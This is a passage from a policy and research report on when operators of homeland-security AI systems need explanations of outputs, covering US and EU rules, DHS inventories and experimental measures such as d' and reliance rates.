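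Other outputs have no such test. Nobody can verify that a hiring algorithm chose the best candidate, since even a successful employee may have been a worse choice than someone the company rejected. Robbins argues that explanations don't solve this problem, comparing them to translations from a language that nobody can read. A second program translates the model's patterns into human terms, but the user can't tell whether the translation is correct. Robbins therefore advises against using black-box models at all where people need to understand the result.

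The comparison overstates the difficulty, because engineers can use deletion tests and planted causes to get some evidence about whether an explanation is faithful. But operators rarely have the tools or time for these tests, so someone else must run them before the system goes into use.

Direct checks have limits too. A bag search holds up the queue, though an explanation that points to the right pocket can shorten the search. Officers can make mistakes when comparing a stranger's face with a passport photograph, and they usually already know what the software found. Staff also tend to check only what a system flags, so its misses go unnoticed.

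Generated text is a mixed case. Robbins notes that people verify the assertions in a text, not the text as such. An analyst can compare each sentence of a summary with its source, but has to read the whole source to find out whether the summary left out an important fact.

### Explaining the decision without explaining the AI

As a compromise, Buijsman would let an agency use an opaque system for serious matters if people can explain the final decision without referring to the system. In a Swedish breast-screening study, one radiologist and an AI system each examined the images independently. A finding by either led to further tests, which were the basis for the final diagnosis. At one health insurer, software approves claims that score highly enough and sends the rest to an employee, who assesses them without AI help. Anyone whose claim is rejected can therefore get the actual reasons from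 the employee who rejected it.

Bag searches already work in much the same way. The detector's alarm leads to a search, and if the officer finds a knife, the knife itself justifies the confiscation. But the detector still influences whose bag the officer opens. If it reacts to a common medical device, people who carry one will face far more searches than others, even though staff can justify everything they confiscate. An agency would notice this by comparing search rates across groups and finding out what sets off the alarms, not by explaining the confiscations.

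The compromise is hardest to apply when the AI output closely resembles the decision. If software recommends refusing a visa, the officer is left to agree or disagree, which is the arrangement Buijsman wants agencies to avoid. The officer still has to make the decision when software finds relevant documents. A summary of the case falls in between, because the facts it includes can strongly favour one answer.

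### What intelligence officials asked for

*AI and Strategic Decision-Making* (Hughes, Carter and colleagues, 2024) examines what ministers and senior officials need to know when an intelligence assessment draws on AI. The Joint Intelligence Organisation and GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, commissioned the work from a research centre at the Alan Turing Institute. The researchers held interviews and focus groups across the UK intelligence community and ran a tabletop exercise with senior officials.

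They concluded that the need for an explanation depends on how much the AI output contributed to the judgement. If a tool merely helped to corroborate a source, describing it may overload readers, or lead them to give the tool too much weight and discard other sources. If an error in the AI output could invalidate the whole assessment, the output deserves a mention. Participants generally thought it would usually be enough to say that AI had played a part, because the analyst remains responsible for evaluating and allowing for error rates. Readers with technical expertise could ask for more detail.

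Analysts themselves need more detail. Hughes and colleagues expect them to see error rates and the origin of the training data, and to condense these into ratings of the model's accuracy and past consistency. The analysts would then combine those ratings into a single confidence rating, which would inform the standard wording British assessments use for probability. Nearly all of this information is about performance, so it would help an analyst decide how far to trust a model but wouldn't explain why the model produced a particular result.

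For high-stakes decisions, participants expected any black-box output to be corroborated by sources that people can interpret. In the exercise, officials were more confident in AI's ability to detect events than in its ability to determine their causes. They saw its findings as grounds for further investigation, but not as enough on their own for high-stakes action. The exercise measured what made officials confident, not whether they made good decisions. The fieldwork also ended in January 2024, and Hughes and colleagues expected demands for assurance to ease as people became more familiar with AI.

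They also advise analysts to avoid a black box if an explainable method would answer the question just as fully, and to weigh the risk of missing something important by not using AI.

### Seven questions to ask about an output

No single theory above settles every case, but together they suggest seven questions.

- Could an explanation change what the operator does? This is a good place to start. If the rules require a search after every alarm, reasons can't affect whether the officer searches, though they may help the officer decide where to look.
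- How serious is an error, and can anyone undo it? The two directions of error often differ. A needless search costs a few minutes, while a missed bomb can kill everyone on board.
- Can the operator check the result directly? A quick and reliable check usually beats an explanation. A slow or intrusive one leaves room for an explanation to help decide when to use it.
- Do conditions differ from those in the tests? A new scanner or a new smuggling method makes past accuracy a poorer guide. Reasons may reveal that a model has latched on to something irrelevant, but a simple warning that the case is outside its tested range may be quicker to act on.
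- How much time is there? An explanation that nobody can take in before acting belongs in training or review.
- Must the operator give reasons to others? An officer who has to justify a decision to a supervisor needs more than a score to put in writing.
- Can the affected person contest the outcome? If so, the agency needs to be able to reconstruct what happened, possibly months later.

The answers can conflict, as when a serious error is possible but the operator has only seconds to act. More text on the screen won't resolve that conflict. The agency would do better to test the system more thoroughly, show the operator less, and study the reasons for errors later.

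### Needs that arise later

An AI output may need no explanation when the operator acts on it, but may need a detailed one a year later. *In Terms of Explainability* (2026), a paper on software requirements, treats the audience, timing and scope of an explanation as separate requirements. An agency that follows this approach has to specify who should be able to understand what, and when.

Audits and repairs also depend on what the agency has kept. Auditors looking for a pattern of errors need many cases and their outcomes, but may not need an explanation for each. Engineers repairing a model need the exact inputs and software version behind each failure. The agency has to decide what to keep before it starts using the system, because it can't analyse an image or rerun a model version it has deleted.

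An explanation generated later may also differ from what the operator saw. If a reviewer asks a language model to explain last year's summary, the answer will be new text, possibly from a newer model. The reviewer needs the original output, its sources, and the officer's notes.

### What explanations cost

The simplest drawback of explanations is the time they take to read. At three seconds each, reading the explanations for 1,000 alarms takes an officer 50 minutes. Some of that time may be worthwhile, but most alarms that a quick look would settle don't justify it. Explanations can also distract from the thing they explain. An officer studying coloured patches on an X-ray image may overlook an object outside them.

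Another cost is misplaced confidence. A detailed account can make a weak result look well founded, especially if it is plausible but unfaithful.

Disclosing explanations is a particular problem in security, because the feature list that helps a handler investigate a malware alert would also help an attacker rewrite the file to avoid detection. NIST's warning about combined explanations implies that an adversary could also collect individually harmless answers and put them together. Agencies can limit the damage by giving handlers the full list and outsiders much less. But this also gives innocent people less information for contesting a decision, which is one reason to let an independent reviewer see the full record.

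### Five uses compared

The table applies the seven questions to five typical uses. It illustrates the criteria but is not an official rule, and the law may require reasons where the table does not.

| Use | What matters most | Who needs what when deciding | Who needs what afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bag alarm | There are only seconds to decide. A search can settle an alarm, but a missed weapon may be disastrous. | The officer needs the location of the suspect object, and seldom the reasons for the alarm. | Trainers and engineers need explanations of a sample of false alarms and misses. A passenger who complains needs the reason for the search in general terms. |
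| Face mismatch at a checkpoint | The officer can examine the traveller and documents, but may also make a mistake. A poor photograph may be to blame. | The officer needs both images and a warning if quality or angle is poor. The traveller needs to know that the match failed and how else to prove their identity. | Auditors need error rates by group and camera. A traveller who complains needs someone to review the images, the result and the officer's decision. |
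| Malware alert | There may be minutes or hours. Isolating a machine can disrupt vital services, and ignoring the alert can let an attack spread. | The handler needs the features and behaviour behind the alert, because they suggest what to check next. | Engineers need explanations of false alerts and missed attacks. Incident reviewers need the alert, the logs and the handler's reasons. |
| Summary used in an immigration case | An error may do serious and lasting harm. The officer must justify the decision, and the applicant may contest it. | The officer needs a link from each statement to its source, access to the whole file and time to read it. | The applicant needs reasons based on the evidence. A reviewer needs the summary, the sources and a record of how the officer used them. |
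| Forecast of passenger queues | Errors are usually minor, and staff soon see whether the forecast was right. | The shift manager needs a likely range and recent accuracy, and no explanation. | Engineers need explanations only if the forecasts keep failing. |

An explanation at the moment of decision is most justified for the malware alert, because the handler has time to read it and it can change the next step of the investigation. If the explanation mentions an unfamiliar server, for example, the handler can look it up and search other machines for contact with it. Even an imperfect explanation is useful here, as long as the handler treats it as a lead and not as evidence that the file is malicious.

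The immigration summary has the highest stakes for the person affected, but asking the language model for its reasons would be a poor way to protect the applicant. Source links give the officer firmer evidence to check, though they don't show why the model selected those facts or what it omitted. Suppose an applicant's file contains two reports of threats and one statement that the applicant once returned home safely. A summary that mentions only the return could cite its source correctly and still mislead the officer. Only someone who reads the file, or knows it as well as the applicant does, is likely to notice the omission.

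Whether an output needs an explanation can change with its use. The queue forecast needs no explanation while managers use it to schedule breaks. If they began using it to decide when to relax screening, an error could weaken security without anyone noticing. They would then need to know what drives the forecast and whether outsiders could manipulate it.

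## What do law and policy require of homeland security agencies?

In 2021, the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) committed to research on AI explanations. The federal AI rules that now bind it mostly cover testing, training and appeals, and do not require anyone to explain an AI output to the officer who acts on it. European law comes closer to requiring this, but leaves out much of what homeland security agencies do.

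### What DHS has said about explanation

DHS's *S&T Artificial Intelligence & Machine Learning Strategic Plan* (2021) treats explanations that are "understandable and meaningful to DHS stakeholders" as a condition of using AI effectively, and counts oversight bodies among those stakeholders. In the plan, the Science and Technology Directorate (S&T), the department's research arm, committed to supporting technical research into auditing (finding out how a system arrived at its outputs) and research into how people understand and interpret explanations. S&T also hoped that explainable AI would make legal and administrative processes easier for people affected by the department's decisions.

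S&T's plan drew on workshops with operators, programme managers and senior leaders in late 2020. S&T wanted operators who make critical decisions to have "an appropriate level of trust" in AI. This is a better aim than more trust, because an officer can easily trust a poor detector too much. But the plan is a research agenda and doesn't oblige a border agency to give its officers explanations of AI outputs.

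In a May 2025 blog post about a roundtable on generative AI, Brian Henz, S&T's senior science adviser on AI, called explainability a major challenge (Smith, 2025, *DHS S&T’s Brian Henz Discusses Explainability, Other Challenges of GenAI*). He considered it especially important in public services, where AI can significantly affect individuals. He reasoned that decision-makers need to find out where a model went wrong so that they can prevent similar mistakes. Generative AI makes this harder because of how it learns and produces new material. This is mainly an argument for explanations that help engineers and reviewers after an error, and it offers little guidance on what an officer needs before acting.

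DHS had gone further in its January 2025 guide to generative AI for public bodies. Biometric Update's *DHS unveils playbook for deployment of AI by the public sector* describes a requirement for enough transparency and explainability that everyone, including the public, can understand how decisions are made. Current language models can't meet that requirement on their own, because the reasons they give often leave out what changed their answers.

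### From notice and explanation to high-impact AI

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), part of the White House, issues binding rules on AI for federal agencies. OMB's *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), or M-24-10, set minimum practices for AI that affected people's rights or safety. Agencies had until 1 December 2024 to comply or stop using the AI, unless they obtained an extension or waiver.

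Under M-24-10, an agency had to notify people when its use of rights-impacting AI led to an adverse decision about them. It also had to meet "any existing obligations to provide explanations", so the memorandum created no new duty to explain. In a footnote, OMB accepted that exact explanations of AI decisions may not be technically feasible. It suggested that agencies describe the data behind the decision, the design of the AI and the wider process in which they used it. OMB said explanations should be valid, meaningful, useful and as simple as possible, with more detail for riskier decisions.

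Immigration regulations already generally require an officer who denies an application for an immigration benefit to give the specific reasons in writing. The officer has to explain the denial but not the AI output, so an officer who relied on an AI summary could comply by citing evidence in the file without mentioning the summary.

In April 2025, OMB replaced M-24-10 with M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025). The new memorandum combined rights-impacting and safety-impacting AI into a single category, high-impact AI. The Federation of American Scientists (2026) describes it as a more flexible model that leaves more to each agency.

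| Duty | M-24-10 (March 2024 to April 2025) | M-25-21 (since April 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Explain the decision to the person affected | Only where another rule already required it | No provision |
| Notify the person | Yes, after an adverse decision involving rights-impacting AI | No general duty to notify individuals |
| Train operators | To interpret and act on outputs, and to combat automation bias | To interpret and act on outputs, and to manage risks |
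| Provide human oversight | Agencies had to identify decisions that AI could not make without additional oversight | Oversight must suit the high-impact use, with a fail-safe where practicable |
| Offer review or appeal | Yes, where practicable, for rights-impacting AI | Yes, when appropriate |
| Let people opt out | Yes, where practicable, for rights-impacting AI, but not for criminal investigations | Only in pilots, when possible |

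The loss of individual notice probably matters most. A month before the change, ACLU (2025), writing for a coalition of civil society groups, urged OMB to keep the public descriptions of AI systems and notice to "negatively affected individuals". OMB kept the public inventory but dropped individual notice. A traveller may now be able to appeal an AI-enabled decision but have no way to know that AI was involved.

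Training requirements changed less. Automation bias, the tendency to favour a machine's suggestion and overlook contrary evidence, is presumably still one of the risks that operators must learn to manage. But neither memorandum specifies what an operator should see on the screen, so an agency could train officers to interpret a red frame or a confidence score without ever showing them why the system produced it.

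In M-25-21, Vought mentions explainable models once, writing that agency policies should aim to promote models that need less data and computing power and are "inherently more explainable, where possible". This resembles Rudin's advice to choose readable models over explanations of black boxes, but the wording leaves agencies free to do otherwise. Vought also asks for processes that enable traceability and transparency in monitoring, again "where possible", but an agency could meet that request by keeping good records without providing explanations.

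The memorandum governs only how agencies use AI and creates no rights for the public. It excludes AI that is part of a national security system. Its risk practices don't apply to elements of the intelligence community, which include DHS's Office of Intelligence and Analysis. As a result, those practices don't cover some of the analysts whose work is hardest to check.

### When an output is a "principal basis"

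AI is high-impact if its output serves as a principal basis for a decision or action with a "legal, material, binding, or significant effect on rights or safety". This can be so even if a person makes the final decision. M-25-21 lists purposes that agencies must presume to be high-impact, including several that are central to homeland security:

- identifying people by their faces or other biometrics in law enforcement
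- detecting weapons in law enforcement
- assessing the risk posed by foreign nationals who seek to enter or stay in the country
- running safety-critical functions of critical infrastructure
- translating in an interaction that directly informs an agency's decision.

Officials can rebut the presumption in writing if the output isn't a principal basis for the decision. The queue forecast in the earlier comparison would almost never qualify as high-impact. A summary in an immigration case might, depending on whether the agency regards it as the basis of the decision or as an aid to reading the file.

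This test depends on how people use the system, not just its design. If officers accept nearly every recommendation from a tool described as advisory, the tool in practice decides most cases. An agency would have to measure how often officers depart from the tool's recommendations to know whether "supportive" is accurate.

Agencies must test high-impact uses of AI before deployment, complete an impact assessment that includes an independent review, and keep monitoring the AI. They must also meet the requirements for training, oversight, appeals and public feedback. A department's chief AI officer can waive a requirement that would increase risk overall or unacceptably impede critical operations, but must recertify the waiver every year. Small, short pilots are exempt. Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to document their compliance or safely stop using the AI.

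### What the DHS inventory shows

DHS publishes a yearly inventory of its AI uses. For 2024, DHS (2024) identified 39 uses that affected safety or rights, 29 of which were in operation. Of those 29, 24 already met the minimum practices, five had short extensions from OMB, and none had a waiver from DHS. New America's *DHS Must Continue Publishing Its AI Inventory* reports that the safety-impacting uses included software that identifies suspected contraband in suitcases. It also criticises DHS for defining the effects of its AI too narrowly.

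The 2025 inventory came out in January 2026 under the new definition. Nextgov's *Law enforcement is the leading DHS use case for AI* (2026) counted 238 entries, 86 of them for law enforcement. FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026) found that DHS had classified 51 of the 205 active uses as high-impact and 108 as not high-impact. DHS had presumed the other 46 to be high-impact but then determined that they weren't, in most cases arguing that the technology only supported decisions.

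One of them was ELITE, a Palantir tool that uses generative AI to help Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) officers extract information from criminal records and warrants. DHS's justification was that ELITE outputs only standardised address data. An address can still determine which door officers knock on, and a wrong one could have serious consequences for the people who live there.

Mobile Fortify is a high-impact use of AI that went into the field before its safeguards were ready. ICE and Customs and Border Protection (CBP), the border agency, began using this phone app in May 2025 to compare faces and fingerprints with government records. According to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project, after a face scan the app directs agents either to contact ICE to detain the person or to let the person go. Its output is therefore very close to the decision itself. FedScoop reported that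 in January 2026 ICE still had not finished the impact assessment or the monitoring protocols, and had no fail-safe or appeal process.

DHS updated its AI inventory in July 2026, three months after OMB's deadline. FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) counted more than 50 high-impact uses and found that DHS had generally filled in the sections on risk management. Those sections cover testing, training, fail-safes and appeals, but FedScoop's list of the requirements does not mention explanation. DHS also writes the entries itself, and an entry may record that operators received training without showing whether they can now recognise a wrong output.

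Some of the changes took systems outside the scope of the rules. CBP downgraded a mobile identity tool for travellers without giving a reason and deleted the risk information it had already published. ICE moved a licence plate reader back to pilot status, although it had been operational since September 2025, and removed its risk information. By contrast, the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which runs airport checkpoints, reclassified a screening tool called Answer Engine as high-impact, but the entry marked an appeal process as "not applicable". Tom Bowman, of the Center for Democracy & Technology, objected that the tool could lead to someone being detained or refused travel.

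Auditors had already questioned how complete the inventories were. In *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), GAO, Congress's audit office, found that DHS did not verify its inventory entries for cybersecurity AI and had not fully ensured that the data behind that AI was reliable. In early 2025, the department's inspector general identified 20 areas for improvement and found that DHS had initially left 66 uses out of its mandatory reporting, including ICE's face recognition system, according to Nextgov's *DHS must do more to appropriately govern AI, watchdog finds* (2025). The count of high-impact uses therefore depends on which uses each agency reports as well as how it classifies them.

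### The department's own directives

DHS has its own rules in addition to OMB's. Its January 2025 AI directive, 139-08, prohibits some uses and sets rules for buying AI, according to FedScoop's *New DHS AI directive sets prohibited uses, expands acquisition governance*. The prohibited uses include improper profiling or discrimination, Executive Gov reported. CDO Magazine reported that the directive applies to AI used by intelligence elements and in national security systems, so it covers some of the work that M-25-21 excludes. A separate directive, CBP's *U.S. Customs and Border Protection Artificial Intelligence Use and Reporting*, requires impact assessments for systems that affect civil rights or safety.

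The status of the department's face recognition rules is less clear. Directive 026-11, from September 2023, provided that officers should not use face recognition as the sole basis for civil enforcement. DHS took it off its website about three weeks after President Trump's inauguration, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *DHS removes directive on face-recognition and face-capture technologies from website* (2025). Removing a document from a website does not revoke it, but the project also cites a February 2026 report by *Wired* that DHS removed department-wide limits on face recognition before approving Mobile Fortify. Officers therefore can't assume the 2023 safeguards still apply.

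### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, a 2024 law, gives some people affected by AI a right to an explanation. It applies to companies that develop high-risk AI ("providers") and organisations that use it ("deployers"). The Act classes many tools for law enforcement, migration, asylum and border control as high-risk, including those that assess whether a traveller poses a security risk and those that help officials examine visa applications.

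Article 13 requires providers to make high-risk systems transparent enough for deployers to interpret their outputs and use them appropriately. The instructions must cover the system's accuracy, known risks and limitations. Where applicable, they must also describe any technical features that provide information relevant to explaining an output. This comes close to requiring explanations for operators, but because of the words "where applicable", a provider may be able to comply with good documentation and training material if operators can easily interpret the output without being given reasons for it.

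Under Article 14, the people assigned to oversee a system must be able to understand its capacities and limitations, remain aware of automation bias, interpret its outputs correctly and decide not to follow them. The article mentions interpretation tools as one way to help but does not require any particular kind. For remote biometric identification, such as searching for a face in a crowd, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can lift this rule for law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if lawmakers consider it disproportionate.

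Under Article 86 of the EU AI Act, a person who suffers a significant adverse decision based on the output of a listed high-risk system has an explicit right to a clear and meaningful explanation from the deployer. The explanation must cover the AI's role in the decision-making procedure and the main elements of the decision. Someone refused a visa might learn, for example, that software rated the application as high-risk, that an officer reviewed the rating, and which facts led to the refusal. The article does not require feature scores or an account of the model's calculations, but an authority that does not know why the software gave its rating may struggle to give a meaningful answer. Other EU or national laws can restrict the right, and security agencies are obvious candidates for such restrictions.

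The Act covers the main homeland security uses very unevenly:

| Use | Position under the AI Act |
|---|---|
| Comparing a traveller with their own passport | Generally outside the high-risk list, which excludes simple identity verification and checks of travel documents |
| Identifying an unknown person at a border | High-risk, so Articles 13, 14 and 86 apply |
| Screening baggage | Mostly left to aviation security law, whose future equipment rules must take the Act's technical requirements into account |
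| Detecting malware | Usually outside the high-risk list, because tools used solely for cybersecurity don't count as safety components of critical infrastructure |
| Analysing intelligence | Outside the Act if the system is exclusively for national security |

A provider can also argue that a system on the high-risk list does not pose a significant risk, for instance because it only performs a preparatory task. This exemption resembles the American one for outputs that aren't a principal basis for a decision, and it could raise the same difficulty with case summaries. The European exemption is narrower in one respect, since a listed system that profiles people is always high-risk.

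The Act as adopted in 2024 applied these duties from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them for the uses discussed here, until 2 December 2027 at the latest, so an agency needs to check for amendments before relying on the original date. The 2024 text also gave public authorities until August 2030 to bring many existing systems into line, and gave the EU's large migration and border databases until the end of 2030.

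### Does anyone have to prove that explanations work?

None of these texts requires an agency to show that explanations improve its operators' decisions. Among the American texts, M-25-21 comes closest, because an impact assessment must identify the AI's expected benefit and compare it with existing processes. But the assessment covers the benefit of the system as a whole, so the agency doesn't have to test officers with and without an explanation. It can also use "qualitative analysis" instead of measurements to support the expected benefit.

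The choice of expected benefit also affects what evaluators measure. DHS's inventory entry for *Mobile Fortify* lists the expected benefits as greater speed and efficiency in identifying people and organising identity information. The tool could do well in an evaluation of those benefits even if agents accepted more false matches than before.

M-24-10 was somewhat more demanding. It required agencies to test AI in conditions close to real use, take account of operators' feedback, and consider failures caused by the way people used the system. Careful testing might have revealed that an explanation misled officers, but the memorandum didn't require agencies to check for this.

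The EU AI Act requires providers to assess, in their technical documentation, which oversight measures a system needs, including technical measures that help deployers interpret its outputs. Providers must therefore consider whether operators can understand the system, but they could complete the assessment without testing whether border officers make fewer mistakes when they see an explanation.

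## How can a test show that an explanation helped?

An agency can run an experiment to test whether explanations improve its operators' decisions. Operators judge the same cases with the same AI outputs, and the only difference is whether the outputs come with explanations.

### The comparison that isolates the explanation

In an invented example, officers find 70% of hidden knives on their own, 85% with red frames from detection software, and 85% with red frames and written reasons. A vendor who tested only the first and third conditions could truthfully report that explainable AI raised detection by 15 percentage points, even though the written reasons added nothing. Müller cites a 2022 review by Schemmer and others that found this pattern in practice. People did better with explained AI than on their own, but no better than with AI that gave no explanations.

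Researchers can test the same people with and without explanations, so that differences in skill between people don't affect the comparison. But people carry over what they learn from the first round to the second, so half of them should start with explanations and nobody should see the same bag twice. Testing separate groups avoids this problem but requires more people, and researchers should assign them to the groups at random.

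*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) split 240 people into four groups of 60, each of which saw a different version of the display. Participants judged whether the asking prices of used cars were reasonable. The researchers generated the AI's advice beforehand so that everyone who saw a given car got the same overall verdict. The groups were large enough to reliably detect a difference of about six percentage points between two versions, or just under four when the researchers pooled versions. Many published experiments with small groups could easily miss an effect of that size.

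An explanation may also help for reasons unrelated to its content, for instance by making people slow down. Researchers can test for this by giving some people a sham explanation. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, reanalysed an experiment by Lai and Tan in which people tried to spot fake hotel reviews. Highlighting the words that mattered to the AI raised accuracy by 10 percentage points, while highlighting random words raised it by 7, and the margins of error overlapped. Most of the benefit may therefore have had little to do with how the AI reached its answer.

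### Hits, false alarms and response bias

An officer's decision about whether to search a bag has four possible outcomes. Searching a bag that contains a prohibited item is a hit, and clearing it is a miss. Searching a harmless bag is a false alarm, and clearing it is a correct rejection. The hit rate is the share of bags with prohibited items that the officer searches, and the false alarm rate is the share of harmless bags that the officer searches.

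An officer who searches every bag has a hit rate of 100% and no skill at all. Researchers call a general tendency to say yes or no response bias, and they use a measure called sensitivity, or d', to separate skill from it:

d' = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

The function z converts a percentage into a position on the normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 80% becomes 0.84 and 20% becomes −0.84. Here is an invented example:

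| Display | Hit rate | False alarm rate | z(hit rate) | z(false alarm rate) | d' |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red frame only | 80% | 10% | 0.84 | −1.28 | 2.12 |
| Red frame and explanation | 90% | 20% | 1.28 | −0.84 | 2.12 |

The explanation raised the hit rate by ten points but did not change d'. By this measure, officers became more willing to search bags but no better at identifying dangerous ones. An agency could have got the same result by telling officers to search more bags.

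However, d' relies on the assumption that dangerous bags vary as much as harmless ones in how suspicious they look. This doesn't seem to hold for baggage, because prohibited items range from obvious guns to well-hidden blades. Sterchi, Hättenschwiler and Schwaninger (2019), in *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage*, analysed an experiment in which 31 professional screeners followed their normal practice in one condition and were instructed to report threats more readily in the other. Their d' was lower in the second condition, although the instruction should not have made them less skilled.

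A related measure, d_a, allows for unequal variation through a number s, and stayed constant with s set at 0.6:

d_a = √(2 / (1 + s²)) × [z(hit rate) − s × z(false alarm rate)]

A second experiment with 124 officers suggested an s of 0.5, and Sterchi and colleagues recommend reporting d_a with that value alongside d'. In the example above, d_a rises from 1.88 to 2.15. If officers had only become readier to search, their hit rate should have reached about 86%, which is lower than the rate they achieved. The explanation may therefore have improved their skill, though an evaluator who reported only d' would have dismissed it.

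Neither measure shows how officers responded to the AI. Compliance means following the AI when it signals a threat, and reliance means following it when it signals no threat. Reasons attached to red frames directly affect only compliance. But they could also increase reliance if officers start to neglect images without a frame, so a test should include unframed bags.

### Right and wrong AI outputs

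Overall accuracy can rise while operators get worse at catching the AI's mistakes. In the car-price experiment, the simplest display showed only the AI's overall verdict. The fullest one added separate verdicts based on the photographs and the specifications, and explained all three. Accuracy was 61.8% with the simplest display and 66.9% with the fullest, but that difference alone doesn't show whether participants got better at catching the AI's mistakes.

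| | Simplest display | Fullest display |
|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI when it was right | 67.8% | 77.4% |
| Overruled the AI when it was wrong | 43.8% | 35.4% |

People mostly agreed with the AI more often. That raised their scores because the AI was right about 75% of the cars, but accepting every verdict would have scored 75%, above the average in all four groups. Considered separately, explanations had a smaller effect. They raised agreement with right advice from 69.9% to 74.6%, while the rate of overruling wrong advice fell from 40.0% to 37.7%, which could be chance. Mishra and colleagues describe the gain in accuracy as more "appropriate reliance", using "reliance" to mean following AI advice of any kind.

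Researchers often ask people to answer once before seeing the AI's advice and again afterwards, to find out whether it changed their minds. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments, 20 of which used this procedure. Asking twice distinguishes people whom the AI misled from people who would have made the same mistake anyway. But a screening officer doesn't normally commit to an answer before the red frame appears, and having to do so may make people think harder than they would at work.

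### When corrections are worth the cost

An explanation that helps operators catch the AI's errors can also lead them to overrule it when it is right. To weigh these effects, let e be the share of AI outputs that are wrong. Let c be the rise in the chance that the operator corrects a wrong output, and f the rise in the chance that the operator overrules a right one. For yes-or-no decisions, accuracy changes by e·c − (1 − e)·f, so it improves only if

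e·c > (1 − e)·f

An explanation can lower accuracy even if it raises the share of wrong outputs that officers correct by ten times as much as the share of right outputs they overrule. Suppose that e = 0.05, c = 0.20 and f = 0.02, which are hypothetical values. Among 10,000 outputs, 500 are wrong, and officers correct 100 more of them with the explanation. The other 9,500 are right, and officers overrule 190 more of those. They therefore make 90 more wrong decisions, and accuracy falls by 0.9 percentage points.

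The explanation fails to improve accuracy because the AI is usually right. With the same c and f, the explanation would break even at an AI error rate of about 9% and give a gain of 3.5 points at an error rate of 25%. Better AI therefore leaves less room for explanations to improve accuracy, even if operators use them equally well.

Accuracy counts all errors equally, but in security work they are seldom equally bad. In this example, the explanation is worthwhile if the benefit of correcting a wrong output is more than 1.9 times the harm of overruling a right one (190 divided by 100). If the corrections caught bombs that the software had missed, and the overruled outputs led only to needless searches, the agency should accept the lower accuracy. If the corrections only spared harmless passengers a search, while officers dismissed some alarms about real weapons, the same figures would be a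 reason to remove the explanation. An evaluation should therefore report missed threats and false alarms separately for each kind of AI error.

Reading time raises the break-even ratio further. Suppose each overruled output leads to a needless five-minute search and each explanation takes three seconds to read. The searches take 950 minutes and the reading takes 500, so each of the 100 corrections has to be worth 14.5 minutes, or 2.9 searches. An explanation that showed officers where to look could shorten searches, so a test should time the whole inspection, not just the part at the screen.

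### What trust and satisfaction ratings measure

Questionnaires are much cheaper than experiments of this kind. Trust scales measure how far people feel they can depend on a system. In *Evaluating Trustworthiness of AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems*, Salehi, Ba and colleagues (2023) used two common trust scales to validate MAST, a checklist for designing and evaluating AI. One has 12 items on general trust in automation, and the other has 15 on a system's purpose, process and performance. Satisfaction ratings typically record whether people found an explanation clear and useful.

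All of these measures record attitudes. As Raees and Papangelis point out, people may trust a system because it agrees with them, or distrust one they have to use anyway. An officer who accepts every alarm, right or wrong, may give the system the highest rating. If a persuasive explanation makes officers accept more wrong outputs, the trust score can rise as their decisions get worse.

Ratings and performance can diverge. Müller found that saliency maps often increased people's trust without improving their joint performance with the AI, and that a method people rate higher can perform worse in use. Salehi and colleagues caution that a system that scores well on their checklist may not improve joint performance. Ratings are still worth collecting alongside performance because they can help an agency find confusing wording or predict whether officers will ignore a tool.

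Some researchers instead test understanding by asking people to predict what the AI will do. This is more objective, but it doesn't show that people make better decisions. Matt Turek, a programme manager at DARPA, described a study of software that detects collapsed lungs in a 2021 presentation (Turek, *Explainable AI (XAI)*). Radiologists who saw example-based explanations could predict the software's answer better than they could predict whether the patient had a collapsed lung.

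### How researchers evaluate explanations in practice

DARPA ran a four-year programme on explainable AI from 2017, with 11 teams developing systems and another studying the psychology of explanation. The Naval Research Laboratory served as independent evaluator. According to Gunning and Aha (2019), in *DARPA’s Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, the plan was to compare four conditions:

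- the explainable system with its explanations switched off
- the same system with full explanations
- the same system with parts of the explanations removed, to find out which parts mattered
- a state-of-the-art system that offered no explanations.

The last condition matters because developers sometimes have to change a model to make it explainable. If the change makes the model less accurate, a test that only switches the explanations on and off won't reveal the loss.

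The evaluators planned to measure satisfaction, understanding, task performance and appropriate trust, and to give "extra credit" for letting users correct errors. About 12,700 people took part in the programme's studies, 10,800 of them without supervision, for example through online work platforms. Turek reported that users preferred AI with explanations, but that explanations improved performance only if the task was hard enough. They helped more when the AI was wrong, but the effort of interpreting them could make performance worse.

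These lessons fit the trade-off above, since explanations that help only when the AI is wrong become less useful as it improves. But Turek's slides give no effect sizes, and the teams in the first phase chose their own test problems, so it is hard to use the programme's results to rank methods or predict how much one would help at a checkpoint.

Outside such programmes, many researchers do not measure decisions. In 2025, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University reviewed research on AI recommendation systems and found five approaches to evaluation: case studies, comparisons between systems, adjusting a model's settings to see what changes, surveys, and operational evaluations. Researchers used these far more often to check that a system met its specifications than to check that it worked as intended in the real world. A malware tool could pass the first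 check by listing the right features and fail the second because handlers misread the list. In *Key Takeaways from “Putting Explainable AI to the Test”*, CSET recommends investing in evaluation standards and in people who can apply them. The review did not cover security systems or establish whether researchers in other fields have the same habits.

In *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) found 18,254 papers on explainable AI, of which 253 mentioned human testing in the title or abstract and 128 had actually done some. That share, 0.7%, is probably much too low, because the search missed any paper that described its user study in terms the search didn't include. But even in an earlier survey they cite, of 300 papers from leading conferences, only one in five had tested with users.

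The tests were often poor, too. Thirteen of the 128 papers didn't report how many people took part. In many of the papers, participants did little more than say whether they thought the output was explainable, or choose between the new explanation and an obviously bad one, such as one with grammatical errors.

### How much could an explanation add?

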